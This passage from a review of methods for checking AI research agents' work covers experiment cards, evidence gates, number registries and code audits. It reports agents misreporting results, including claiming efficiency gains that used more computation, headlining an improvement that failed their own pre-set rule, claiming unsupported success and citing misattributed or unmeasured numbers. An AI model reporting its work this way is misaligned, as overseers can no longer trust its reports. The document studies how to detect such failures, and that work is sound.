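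Eulig proposes testing such an explanation by turning it into a prediction. Someone works out what the agent's stated reason implies at a distance the agent did not use to justify it, then compares that with the simulation. In the electricity example, this would mean working out what the temperature explanation predicts for April. The check flagged four of the seven cases. The other three needed a separate comparison with the one-nanosecond measure, which is possible only when somebody already knows a good measure.

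Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so seven out of seven isn't a detection rate. One of the four flags also depended on chance. A Gemini agent had claimed that muons always show the wider spread, but its single run at 25 metres showed the opposite. When Eulig combined many runs, muons again showed the wider spread. Eulig still counts this as a failure because the agent saw the reversal and called its measure robust anyway. But a check based on one noisy run can reject a correct prediction, just as one lucky run can support a useless method, so the check needs repeated runs too.

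The study covers one simulation and uses old models, and Eulig alone decided which explanations were wrong. Newer agents seem to know more physics but still have the problem to some extent. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on complete physics projects, reports that physics mistakes did not cause most of the failures in GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts. In a typical failure, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Eulig's check avoids this circularity when the simulation supplies the answer at the new distance, but a wrong explanation can still pass if it happens to predict every tested case correctly.

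## Records that tie each addition to its evidence

Eulig had to work out afterwards what each agent's explanation predicted. Several projects from 2026 instead make the agent write down its evidence, and sometimes its prediction, in a grounding record attached to the addition. A run can contradict a prediction the agent recorded beforehand, but an entry made afterwards mainly helps readers find where a claim came from.

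### The experiment card

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a system of research agents at Caltech that studied how a simulated four-legged robot navigates a room full of obstacles. The robot's controller trains at one obstacle density. Its score is an average of its success rates at six densities, from a quarter of the training density to four times it, with extra weight on the crowded rooms. An earlier version of the system, modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch, had drifted towards refining whichever setup was currently best.

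In the new version, each experiment changes one aspect of a named earlier setup and has a card with seven parts. The agents fill in four parts before training: the experiment's identity and the result to beat, the motivation, a description of the change, and the expected result. The motivation must connect the experiment to an earlier finding or an open question. The expected result must include a falsification clause, which states what outcome would count against the hypothesis. Once the experiment runs, no agent may change the motivation or the expected result. The other three parts hold the score, an analysis that separates findings from interpretation, and the next open question.

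A separate agent compares the code with the card before anything runs. This check might have caught the ninety-second windows in Meiklejohn's second notebook.

### A worked record

In an invented example, an agent that forecasts a city's electricity demand is testing whether to keep its module for sorting holidays by type. The forecaster gets a score out of 100, and higher is better. Three runs without the module, identical except for their random starting points, score 71.2, 71.8 and 71.5. Since these runs differ by up to 0.6 points, the agent decides to keep the module only if it adds at least 1.0 point.

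| Field | When the agent writes it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Before the run | Does sorting holidays by type improve the forecast? |
| Reason | Before the run | Offices close on all public holidays, but shops close only on some |
| Source | Before the run | None; the agent's own idea |
| Change | Before the run | Add the holiday module and nothing else |
| Expected result | Before the run, then locked | The average of three runs rises by at least 1.0; otherwise remove the module |
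| Result | After the run | 71.6, 72.0 and 71.7 |
| Decision | After the run | Gain of 0.27; module removed |

The average rises from 71.5 to about 71.77, a gain of 0.27, which misses the target, so the module is removed. The locked "Expected result" field stops the agent from rewriting its prediction. Without the lock, the agent could change the entry to "a small but consistent improvement" and report a success. The agent can still write that the gain looks consistent, but only under the result, where a reader will see it next to the missed target.

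The removed module quite possibly had a small real benefit. When runs are paired by starting point, those with the module did better in all three comparisons, by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 points. The project had decided beforehand that a benefit this small wouldn't justify the extra code. A stricter record would also include a prediction of where the gain should appear, such as on public holidays but not on ordinary Tuesdays. Checking that prediction would test the reason the module was expected to help, as well as the module itself.

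The lock has to be outside the agent's control. If the agent can edit the file or its history, the record is only another written rule like those in Meiklejohn's notebooks. Even with a secure lock, the agent can set the target at 0.1 in the first place, or open a new record for a slightly different module and try again. So someone has to check how the agent chose its targets and how many records it opened.

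### What happened with the cards

The robot project had a real case similar to the holiday module. One group of experiments added a reward for braking when a collision was close. The average score rose from 83.0 to 85.63, but the card had required a gain of 3 points, so the agents recorded the hypothesis as falsified, which again means that the prediction failed. A loop that keeps every improvement would have kept the change. Luck may account for part of the gain, since the baseline came from a single training run, but some of it may be real, since the three runs with the new reward scored close together.

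Failed predictions also led to the project's best score from training alone. The agents were training a controller to imitate an expert program, and they added a training term meant to make the controller's behaviour less dependent on obstacle density. The term did this, but the score dropped by 4.76 points. According to the analysis on the card, the score fell because the controller had become half as sensitive to obstacles when deciding whether to turn. After a second attempt also failed, the agents examined the expert and found that it had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps. They enabled it to sidestep and brake, recorded new demonstrations and retrained the same controller. The score reached 90.96, 12.24 points above the baseline. (The project's highest score, 92.43, came from adding a collision filter to a controller that the agents had already trained.) Under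 a plain keep-or-discard rule, the agents would have discarded the first two attempts without investigating why they had failed.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues ran the whole system twice, once with access to an "oracle" that contained one researcher's views on what makes research worthwhile, and once without it. Each run completed 27 experiments, and the agents recorded 20 hypotheses as falsified with the oracle and 19 without it. Since neither run drifted towards chasing the score, the researchers conclude that the cards and the division of labour among the agents are enough to prevent drift.

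Both versions in their experiment used cards, however, so it tested the effect of the oracle, not of the cards. The only system without cards to compare against is the earlier one, which differed in other ways too. The new system's instructions also described understanding as the goal and a higher score as only a test of it, which alone may have discouraged agents from chasing scores. A different researcher operated each version, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the oracle's effect either.

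The cards also did little good where no agent read them. In the version without the oracle, the agents worked in separate streams that could not see each other's failures. Seven streams each worked out that the expert program was the problem before one of them acted on it.

### A log with no prediction

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, used a simpler record over a longer period. One agent spent about ten weeks designing an image classifier and tested roughly a hundred hypotheses. Each got a log entry with seven fields:

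1. a title naming the single variable changed
2. the motivation
3. the basis in the literature
4. the exact change
5. the model's size and computing budget
6. the result
7. whether the agent kept the change

Before each run, the agent recorded the motivation, the relevant literature, the planned change and the budget. If it had no paper, repository or similar source to cite, it had to label the idea an "internal extrapolation", so readers at least know that nothing outside the project supports it. The agent changed one variable at a time, which made it clearer which change caused a result but prevented it from discovering two ideas that work only together.

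Unlike the experiment card, this template doesn't ask for an expected gain. The agent was supposed to keep any change that beat the current best, a rule that would have kept the holiday module. It kept one change that raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is a single picture on the standard test set of 10,000, but discarded a later change that also gained 0.01. Most changes had only one run, so neither result means much, and the log contained no target to judge them against.

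Before the agent was required to cite a source or declare an extrapolation, it cited no papers, and 5% of its hypotheses changed the program's code instead of only its settings. Afterwards, it cited at least 24 papers, and 76% of its hypotheses changed the code. The proportion of hypotheses that succeeded rose only from 36% to 38%. The agent gained access to the literature and permission to edit code at the same time as the rule was introduced, so the rule's own effect is unknown.

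Safdar and Saadeldin briefly dropped the template to save tokens and report that this "measurably degraded decision quality", but they give no measurement. They studied a single run and present their recommendations as hypotheses for others to test.

The log also shows that an agent can write down a diagnosis and then ignore it. Near the end of the project, the agent repeatedly wrote that it needed a fundamentally different design, then on the next turn proposed another small variation on the current one. The workflow did not require it to act on what it had written.

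One recommendation is to record the conditions under which each finding held. For example, blending pairs of training images hurt accuracy on the first dataset but helped on a harder one with a larger model. The agent had carried over the old setting without checking it, and retested such settings only after a person told it to.

### Records written for other agents

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a broader format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a folder that another agent can use without reconstructing the research from a finished paper. Its four parts contain the reasoning and claims, the code, the project's history including its dead ends, and the raw results.

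Each claim has its own entry. According to *From Prose to Properties* (2026), the entry gives the statement, the conditions under which it applies, what would disprove it, its current status, the experiments behind it, a description of their evidence, and any related claims. A claim about the holiday module, for example, might apply only to this city and these years. These fields help a reader find the evidence, but they include no test that a computer could run to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

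*XScientist* (2026) uses ARA folders to preserve failed, repaired and abandoned experiments as well as successful ones. An agent that inherits only the final success cannot tell whether the previous agent changed the metric halfway through or dropped a comparison that went badly. The software checks that the history is well formed, for example that every link leads to an existing experiment and that no experiment is its own ancestor. These checks can't detect an experiment that the previous agent never recorded.

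### Claims that a program can check

An ARA folder can hold a success and a later failure with no record of whether the failure undermines the success. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) introduces Lara, a language for stating such relationships. An author, human or AI, writes each claim both as an ordinary sentence and as a formal statement, lists the evidence, and names the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Each rule comes with questions that the author has to answer, such as whether the sample was large enough. The program also includes objections, which can target the evidence, the conclusion or the step between them.

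A checker then gives each claim one of four statuses. A claim is a *gap* if no complete argument supports it, *justified* if at least one complete argument survives every objection, and *defeated* if objections overturn all its complete arguments. It is *contested* if no argument for it is accepted but some remain undecided, as when two arguments only attack each other. One objection can also overturn another, which restores the original argument.

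In He and Liu's main example, a new method scores 0.74 and the old one 0.71. The author claims that the new method improves accuracy but hasn't answered a mandatory question about whether the effect holds on other data, so the claim counts as a gap. In a second version of the program, the author answers the question but also enters an objection, which defeats the claim. The objection is based on an earlier dead end, in which the effect vanished when the data changed. The narrower claim that 0.71 is less than 0.74 remains justified in both versions.

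This separation would be useful for the holiday module. The arithmetic behind the 0.27-point gain is correct, but it doesn't follow that the module improves forecasts in general. An agent writing in prose can make that inference without anyone noticing. In Lara, the agent has to state the inference as a step and answer the questions attached to it.

Lara's checker has been tested much more for correctness than for usefulness to researchers. To test correctness, He and Liu ran it on 673 inputs with definite verdicts and 66 malformed ones, and they proved most of the theory behind it in Lean. The tests cover whether the checker applies its rules correctly, and the example programs show what the language can express, but neither measures whether agents reach better conclusions by using Lara.

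The checker also takes the evidence as given, so it won't catch a score that the agent entered but no run produced, as long as the arithmetic is correct. It can't tell whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence beside it either, so a person has to check that, as mathematicians had to do for the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A dead end in the record has no effect until someone raises it as an objection, and an agent trying to get its claim accepted has little reason to do so.

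### Measuring whether a report can be audited

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Auditable Autonomous Research standard for reports that draw on published sources. The agent builds a graph that links each source to the reasoning that uses it, and then to the claims in the report. Each link also records the type of relationship, such as support or contradiction. A report counts as auditable if checking it takes far less effort than producing it and doesn't require rerunning the experiments.

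The standard has four measures. The last column of the table applies them to an invented report.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations that support their claim, divided by all citations | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses, divided by all such conflicts | 1 of 4, or 25% |
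| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 3 minutes |

Half of the citations in the invented report don't support what the agent wrote, though the report looks well sourced because nearly every claim has one. Rasheed and colleagues cite research in which the citation accuracy of such agents ranged from 40% to 80%. They attribute part of the problem to search by similarity. A paper showing that a treatment works and one showing that it fails mention the same treatment and illness, so a search may return either one to support the same claim.

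Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their proposed standard with one constructed example of four sources and three claims, and they report no experiment with it. Some of the measures would be hard to apply. To calculate contradiction transparency, an auditor needs to know every conflict between the sources, including those the agent missed. To judge soundness, a person or a language model must decide whether each source supports the claim. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim to estimate audit effort quickly, but a single link to a 300-page report can take longer to check than five links to small tables.

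A graph of sources also might not reveal that an experiment missed its goal. Rasheed and colleagues describe an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI. The agent tried to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation, and the agent still claimed better training efficiency in its paper. The result would have counted as a failure under an experiment card that required less computation.

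In all these formats, a required field only guarantees that some text is there, and an agent can write a plausible motivation for almost any module. The models that Goel and colleagues asked to justify their own code missed most of the unneeded parts. The most useful fields are therefore those that someone can check against something the agent didn't write, such as a score, a log file or the text of a cited paper.

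### Good records of minor questions

Research can also be hardly worth doing even when its record is accurate and complete. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose their own questions in five runs. People set only the broad area of problems in society that the agents could study with public data. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions and selected one per run. The chosen topics included tree cover in the United States, crop diversity in Switzerland and the mapping of small wetlands.

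The agents saved each plan before the experiments that used it. They could add to their records but were not supposed to alter earlier entries. They listed the evidence for every claim and marked the exploratory ones, which made up 54 of the 83 claims in the final papers. A single command regenerated the numbers, tables and figures. A reviewing agent from a different model family ran that command on all five first drafts, reproduced the reported results, and gave each draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability.

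The same reviewer gave them 2 or 3 out of 5 for novelty. Two other AI models reviewed the final papers without seeing the records. They gave average scores of 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and even lower scores for how widely the results applied. In 19 of the 20 outside reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design.

The procedure for choosing questions may have helped steer the agents towards similar topics. Four of the five built their studies around the same kind of satellite data, although no agent could see another's run. The procedure required a recent technology with public outputs and a public source of correct answers. Having correct answers made the work easier to verify, but the requirements left only a few well-documented options.

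One run also shows why someone has to read the records. The agent tested whether satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water conditions. Before seeing the results, it wrote a rule for when it could credit an improvement to the satellite data. As a control, it repeated the analysis with the satellite data shuffled, and the shuffled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The agent still presented the improvement in its abstract, without applying its own rule. The reviewer noticed, and the agent rewrote the paper to say it had not established any benefit from the satellite data.

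Saving the rule in advance was worthwhile because the reviewer could still find it in the records. But nothing had made the agent apply it, and anyone who read only the first abstract would have been misled.

The novelty scores are weaker evidence than the reproduced numbers because AI models gave all the ratings, and nobody has compared them with human judgments of the same papers. A separate human evaluation is planned. The study also had no runs without the records, so it can't show whether keeping them made the questions better or worse.

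## Automatic checks on reported results

Good records don't stop an agent from writing a report that contradicts them, as the wetlands study showed. Software can find some of these contradictions in seconds, and unlike the written rules in Meiklejohn's notebooks, it can stop the work when a check fails. But the software needs the agent's files, and Ding and colleagues found that developers release most systems without the records needed to reproduce a run. These checks therefore work best inside the system that did the research, or on the few collections of papers released with everything the agents wrote.

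### No claim without a run

The simplest false report is that a task is done when it isn't. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that allows a claim of completion into the report only if a recorded run supports it.

Before a task starts, the agent fills in a contract that names the run's identifier, the measurements the run will record and the files it will produce. A first gate rejects contracts with missing entries or placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents must also approve the contract. The code then runs and logs its results in MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments. Afterwards, a second gate looks up the identifier in MLflow and confirms that the run finished and that every promised file is there. If the contract set a range for a measurement, the gate also checks that the value falls within it. An agent that fails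 at a gate gets at most two more attempts.

Chen tried three versions of the system on eight small tasks, once each. All three versions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

| | Prompts only | Second gate only | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with verified evidence | 0 | 5 or 6 | 7 |
| Tasks stopped by a gate | No gates | 2 | 1 |
| Total time in minutes | 24 | 28 | 26 |

The prompt-only agent had instructions to reflect on and criticize its work. It claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of these claims. With both gates, a run and files supported every claim that reached the report, and the system took 8.3% longer than the prompt-only version.

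The contrast is smaller than it looks, because logging to MLflow was optional for the prompt-only agent, and a task it completed without logging still counted as a false claim.

The case for two gates is also weaker than Chen suggests. Chen reports a 25% false-claim rate for the one-gate system, based on two tasks, but also describes how the gate blocked both. In one, the agent had promised eight measurements but logged five. In the other, it had put a placeholder where the run identifier should be. Neither claim got through, so the first gate in the two-gate system saved only the time spent on runs that were bound to fail. That gate also stopped a task that the one-gate system had completed with evidence.

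When the first gate rejected the contract with eight measurements, the agent cut it to five and passed. The cut may have been sensible, but it means the gates check only whether an agent delivers what it committed to in the contract.

The results warrant some caution. Chen's tables give different counts of the tasks the one-gate system verified, either five or six, and the paper describes several tasks inconsistently. Chen argues that one attempt per task is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. The lookup is predictable, but an agent may log its work in one attempt and not in another.

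Chen also gives an example of an error that the gates could miss. A report gives an accuracy of 94.3%, while the results file contains 76.2%. The second gate can confirm that the file exists and that 76.2% falls within the contract's range, but it doesn't compare that figure with the 94.3% in the report.

### A registry of measured values

AutoResearchClaw, a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper, does make that comparison. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how software builds a registry of every value the experiments produce. The registry contains averages, standard deviations and individual run results, each filed under its experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it, and software fills in tables from the registry before the agent receives them.

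When the draft is finished, a program extracts every number and looks for it in the registry under the right condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, the program replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder. A paper that claimed 94.3% accuracy would fail if the registry contained only 76.2%.

To find out what each part of the system contributed, Liu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and ran the system without human help on ten machine-learning topics. They ran each version three times per topic and kept the paper with the best score.

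With the registry check, three of the ten papers scored at least 5 out of 10, the threshold for acceptance. Without it, five did, but a manual audit found that three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. That leaves two accepted papers free of such values without the check and three with it, a difference too small to show that the check improves research. The more useful finding is that papers with unmeasured values could still get acceptable scores. Keeping the best of three attempts may even have favoured them, since invented results can be better than any the agent measured.

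The check prevents some papers from being finished. In a separate experiment with 70 runs and varying amounts of scripted human guidance, 13 runs produced no valid paper. Eleven of these stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without usable measurements. The causes included missing software, datasets that wouldn't load and designs too large for the time available.

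Refusing to write a results section without results is clearly right. But the gate treats a missing software package, which someone could install in a minute, the same as a hopeless experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest letting the system write a draft that states the cause of the failure at the top. When a claim goes beyond its evidence, Google Research's *Science One Framework* restates it more cautiously instead of removing it.

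### Real numbers in the wrong place

A registry of measured values could still let through a real number that belongs to another experiment. AutoResearchClaw guards against this by matching numbers within each condition, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many such errors it catches. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) investigated how common these errors are in the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, the evaluation that gave them research directions from the authors of original papers. An LLM judge had failed 114 of the 135 papers for integrity.

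The judge's detailed verdicts mostly recorded mismatches between what a paper reported and what the agent had done. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced. They failed only 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code. In one typical case, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine.

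Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the result the paper described. For 47 of the other 53, the same value was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The last six appeared in no available file, though the agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result, or taken them from earlier papers. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to something else.

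One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline method's score. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Elsewhere, a result from a single random seed was reported as the average of three seeds.

### Why finding a number proves little

In this sample, the obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one set of papers and 95% in the other. It was bound to accept most of them, because a misattributed number is by definition somewhere in the files.

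Coincidental matches weaken the search further. Suppose an agent's files contain 2,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its paper reports an invented value with three decimal places. There are about 1,000 possible values, so the chance that at least one result rounds to the invented value is about 86%. With four decimal places the chance falls to 18%, but real results tend to cluster around similar values, which raises it again. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of reported numbers, 87% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

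This also makes the four-in-five estimate less certain. If an agent had invented a number, the logs would often contain a coincidental match, and the labelling rules would then count the number as coming from the wrong source. The 0.9992 is almost certainly a mix-up, since the value was recorded as a fidelity for another method. But one paper reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain type, and the only match was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The agent seems unlikely to have got its figure from there. The study's case against simple searches is therefore stronger than its evidence that agents rarely invent numbers.

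### Scoring the context and testing decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It uses no language model and works in five steps.

1. It collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the nearby words. For a number in a table, these are the row label, the column header and the caption.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with their labels. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
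3. It finds the file entries that round to the reported value, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It leaves out large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number fit the label of each matching entry.
5. It repeats the scoring with ten *decoys*, which are slightly wrong versions of the number.

Step 4 calculates the score by dividing the number of shared words by the square root of the number of different words in the two sets combined, then by the square root of the number of words around the claim. In an invented example, a claim has eight relevant words, an entry has five, and they share four. That makes nine different words, so the score is 4 / (√9 × √8), or 0.47. If a nine-word entry shares only one word with the same claim, the score is 1 / (√16 × √8), or 0.09, which is below the checker's minimum of 0.12. Dividing by the combined number of words keeps long,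 general labels from matching everything.

For a reported value of 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, excluding the value itself. The checker certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than all ten decoys. If the files hold a large grid of similar results with similar labels, some decoy will probably score just as well, and the match on the reported value is then weak evidence.

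One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched, and the better one was 0.87487, under a label containing "half chain entropy bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11, just under the threshold.

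The table shows how the rules performed on the 211 hand-labelled numbers. The last column gives the share of deliberately altered values that each rule accepted.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Accepted and traceable | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87% |
| Value and context score | 103 | 95 (92%) | 19% |
| Value, context score and decoys | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1.3% |

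Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score. The decoys cut the acceptance of altered values from 19% to 1.3%, but they also made the checker lose 17 correct certifications, and they didn't make certified numbers more likely to be traceable in this sample. So they mainly protect against invented numbers, which seem to have been less common here than misattributed ones but would be worse to certify.

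Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the checker's thresholds before labelling any numbers, which makes the 78 out of 85 result more trustworthy. They also tested it on new papers after development ended, and 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. But both annotators belonged to the research team. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source".

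### What "not verified" means

The checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper, but most of the rest are probably fine. In the labelled sample, annotators traced 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify, so treating uncertified numbers as false would have been wrong in nearly two thirds of cases.

Many of the misses have ordinary causes. When a sentence reports five numbers, many of its words describe the other four rather than the one being checked, which lowers the score. In other cases, a log line with a vague label scored higher than the correct entry.

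Claude Opus 5.5, given the same text and file entries as the annotators, recognized more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, accepting 95% of them. It also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers, all 19 of which came from the wrong source, while the checker accepted only seven. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues hadn't used to tune any of the methods, the checker and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. A sensible arrangement would be to let the checker certify what it can, use a model to sort the rest, and leave the doubtful cases to a person.

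Much of this checking would be unnecessary if software inserted each result into the paper directly from a labelled file, as AutoResearchClaw does with its tables. The agent would then have fewer chances to copy the wrong result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The averages for the other seven agents were only 8–17%. The checker couldn't process many of the submissions with the largest files, and Astra's figure comes from only four papers.

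The original judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. One possible reason is that the judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, probably to the main results. An agent can get those right and be careless with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of Opus's numbers to confirm it.

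### A second judge passes twice as many

The figure of 114 failures out of 135 also depends on which model was judging. The original judge was GPT-6 Astra, which had written some of the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the submissions to Claude Opus 5.5, with the same instructions and scoring rules. Astra had passed six of the 30. Claude passed 12, including seven that Astra had failed, and rejected one that Astra had passed.

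Chance variation doesn't explain much of this, because each judge nearly always agreed with itself when it graded a paper again. Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. Claude was more lenient towards all three groups and most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the differences in leniency between groups were small enough to be chance.

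The two judges ran in different harnesses with different access to files, so the gap may not be due entirely to the models. Nobody has checked which judge was right where they disagreed. The ranking of the groups therefore deserves more confidence than any particular pass rate. A benchmark that reports how many papers passed should also name the judge.

### When the logs are wrong too

Every number in a paper can match the logs and still be wrong. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *VeriLoop*. An agent split a dataset into segments and fitted a model to each, but its script divided each segment's error by the size of the whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 points are split into four equal segments, and the squared errors in one segment add up to 250. The average squared error is 250 / 250, or 1, and the typical error is its square root, also 1. Dividing by 1,000 instead gives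 an average of 0.25 and a typical error of 0.5, which makes the model look twice as accurate. The script still finishes normally, and the report matches the log.

VeriLoop therefore checks the code as well, in two layers. The first is a set of fixed checks that take milliseconds and use no language model. Some search the scripts for suspicious patterns, such as results typed directly into a print command, made-up data that replaces a missing file, or settings chosen by their test score. Another looks for each reported decimal in the logs and compares the signs, to catch a loss of 1.5 points reported as a gain. The second layer is an audit by a language model that can read the files but not change them. It receives a list of possible defects, but not the first agent's account of its work.

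Yang and colleagues tested both layers on 16 finished projects, half by Claude Haiku and half by OpenAI's Codex. They froze the files so that every check ran on the same work. Seven projects had a defect. Two of the defects arose naturally, and the researchers planted the other five in copies of sound projects. In the table, a model's verdict is the majority of three attempts.

| Check | Defective projects blocked (of 7) | Clean projects blocked (of 9) |
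|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | 5 | 2 |
| Audit by Claude Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
| Audit by Claude Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Audit by Codex | 7 | 0 |
| Fixed checks and Codex, where either can block | 7 | 2 |

The fixed checks missed the wrong division because the code contained no suspicious pattern and the numbers matched the logs. They also missed a report that drew an unsupported conclusion from correct numbers. Four of the five blocks were for the actual defect. The fifth project had a wrong sales total, 720.591 instead of 720.587, but the check also flagged 28 harmless figures that the agent had converted into millions of dollars. The check still blocked the project after the researchers corrected the total.

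Both mistakes on clean work came from matching numbers too literally. One report listed a score as 1.4598 points "below" another, but the log contained −1.4598, so the check treated the sign as changed. The other report gave a range of 0.9965 to 0.9985 for an accuracy of 0.9975. The range was not in any log, but the agent had explained that it calculated the range from 25 errors in 10,000 cases, and the arithmetic is correct.

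Yang and colleagues originally labelled this last project defective and changed the label after an internal review. The change is reasonable, but it affects the results. Under the original label, the fixed checks would have caught six of eight defects and wrongly blocked one of eight clean projects. The Codex audit, which has a perfect record under the revised label, would have missed one defect.

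On this sample, adding the fixed checks to the Codex audit caught no additional problems and blocked two clean projects. The checks do save money, because a project they block doesn't need a paid audit. Yang and colleagues recommend letting the code-pattern checks block a project, since those raised no false alarms, and passing the warnings about numbers to the auditor as leads. That would keep most of the savings without rejecting sound work because of a minus sign.

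The audit results may also make the audits look more reliable than they are. Every model caught all five planted defects, but Claude Sonnet missed the wrong division every time, so natural mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. Even with seven detections out of seven, the 95% interval for the detection rate extends down to 65%. Half the projects Codex audited were its own work, so those audits weren't really done by a second model.

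The researchers had also looked at these 16 projects while finishing the fixed checks. They then ran the checks unchanged on 21 new tasks, 18 of which produced a report. All 18 reports were clean, so the trial measured only false alarms. The code checks raised none. The number check wrongly flagged two of 289 decimals, in two different reports, so a rule blocking any flagged report would have blocked two of the 18. Six reports had no decimals to check.

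Outside these tests, Yang and colleagues ran a later version of VeriLoop on seven showcase papers from another automated system, AI-Researcher. In three of the papers, it found 25 results that were missing from the released logs or higher than anything in them. One paper reported a recall score of up to 0.1226 for a recommendation system, but the highest score in its 12 logs was 0.0693. Another gave final training losses, although all five of its log files were empty. The developers may have other logs they didn't release, so this doesn't prove the numbers are invented.

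### Traceable numbers from an empty experiment

The results in one AutoResearchClaw paper were real measurements, so they passed the registry check, but they were useless. The agent compared eight ways of doing cross-validation on small datasets. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will work on new data by repeatedly training it on one part of the data and testing it on another. All eight methods came out with an error of exactly zero and no variation, so the results didn't show which was best.

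A separate check had warned that the results were identical, but the run continued. Developers could make that warning stop the run, and for this failure they probably should. In a second run on the same topic, the system received scripted human guidance to confirm that the methods gave different results. It then produced a usable comparison, and its quality score rose from 4 to 8 out of 10. But that guidance targeted the flaw that had spoiled the first run, and stopping runs with identical results would not catch results that differ but don't matter.

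EviBound could also approve the run with the zeros, since that run finished and produced files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say their certified numbers may also come from flawed experiments. VeriLoop's auditor can catch a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but it has little basis for flagging a report that accurately describes a pointless comparison.

The electricity agent's "demand volatility" index could pass all four checks in the same way.

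## Audits by other agents and by people

A program that matches numbers to files can't judge whether a "demand volatility" index is worth having. Another agent or a person might be able to, if they read the code and consider what the experiment was for. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have tried this. In the largest, hundreds of agents reviewed one another's work.

### A journal run by agents

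*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall, Markus Buehler and others, appeared in November 2026. According to Maier's account of it, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server with their code and data, and discussed them in chat rooms they set up. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

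A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is much better than the tracing results for the papers from *Into the Unknown*, and it suggests that a system can largely avoid misattributed numbers by recording each link when it produces the number.

Agents also corrected themselves. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory made 32 public corrections before publishing, often within hours. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Lossfunk's agents, by contrast, had announced success after obvious failures. Equal credit for negative results may explain some of the difference, but the agents Maier describes also used newer models.

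In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees were language models that read only the text of a paper. When they stopped work because of a credit outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

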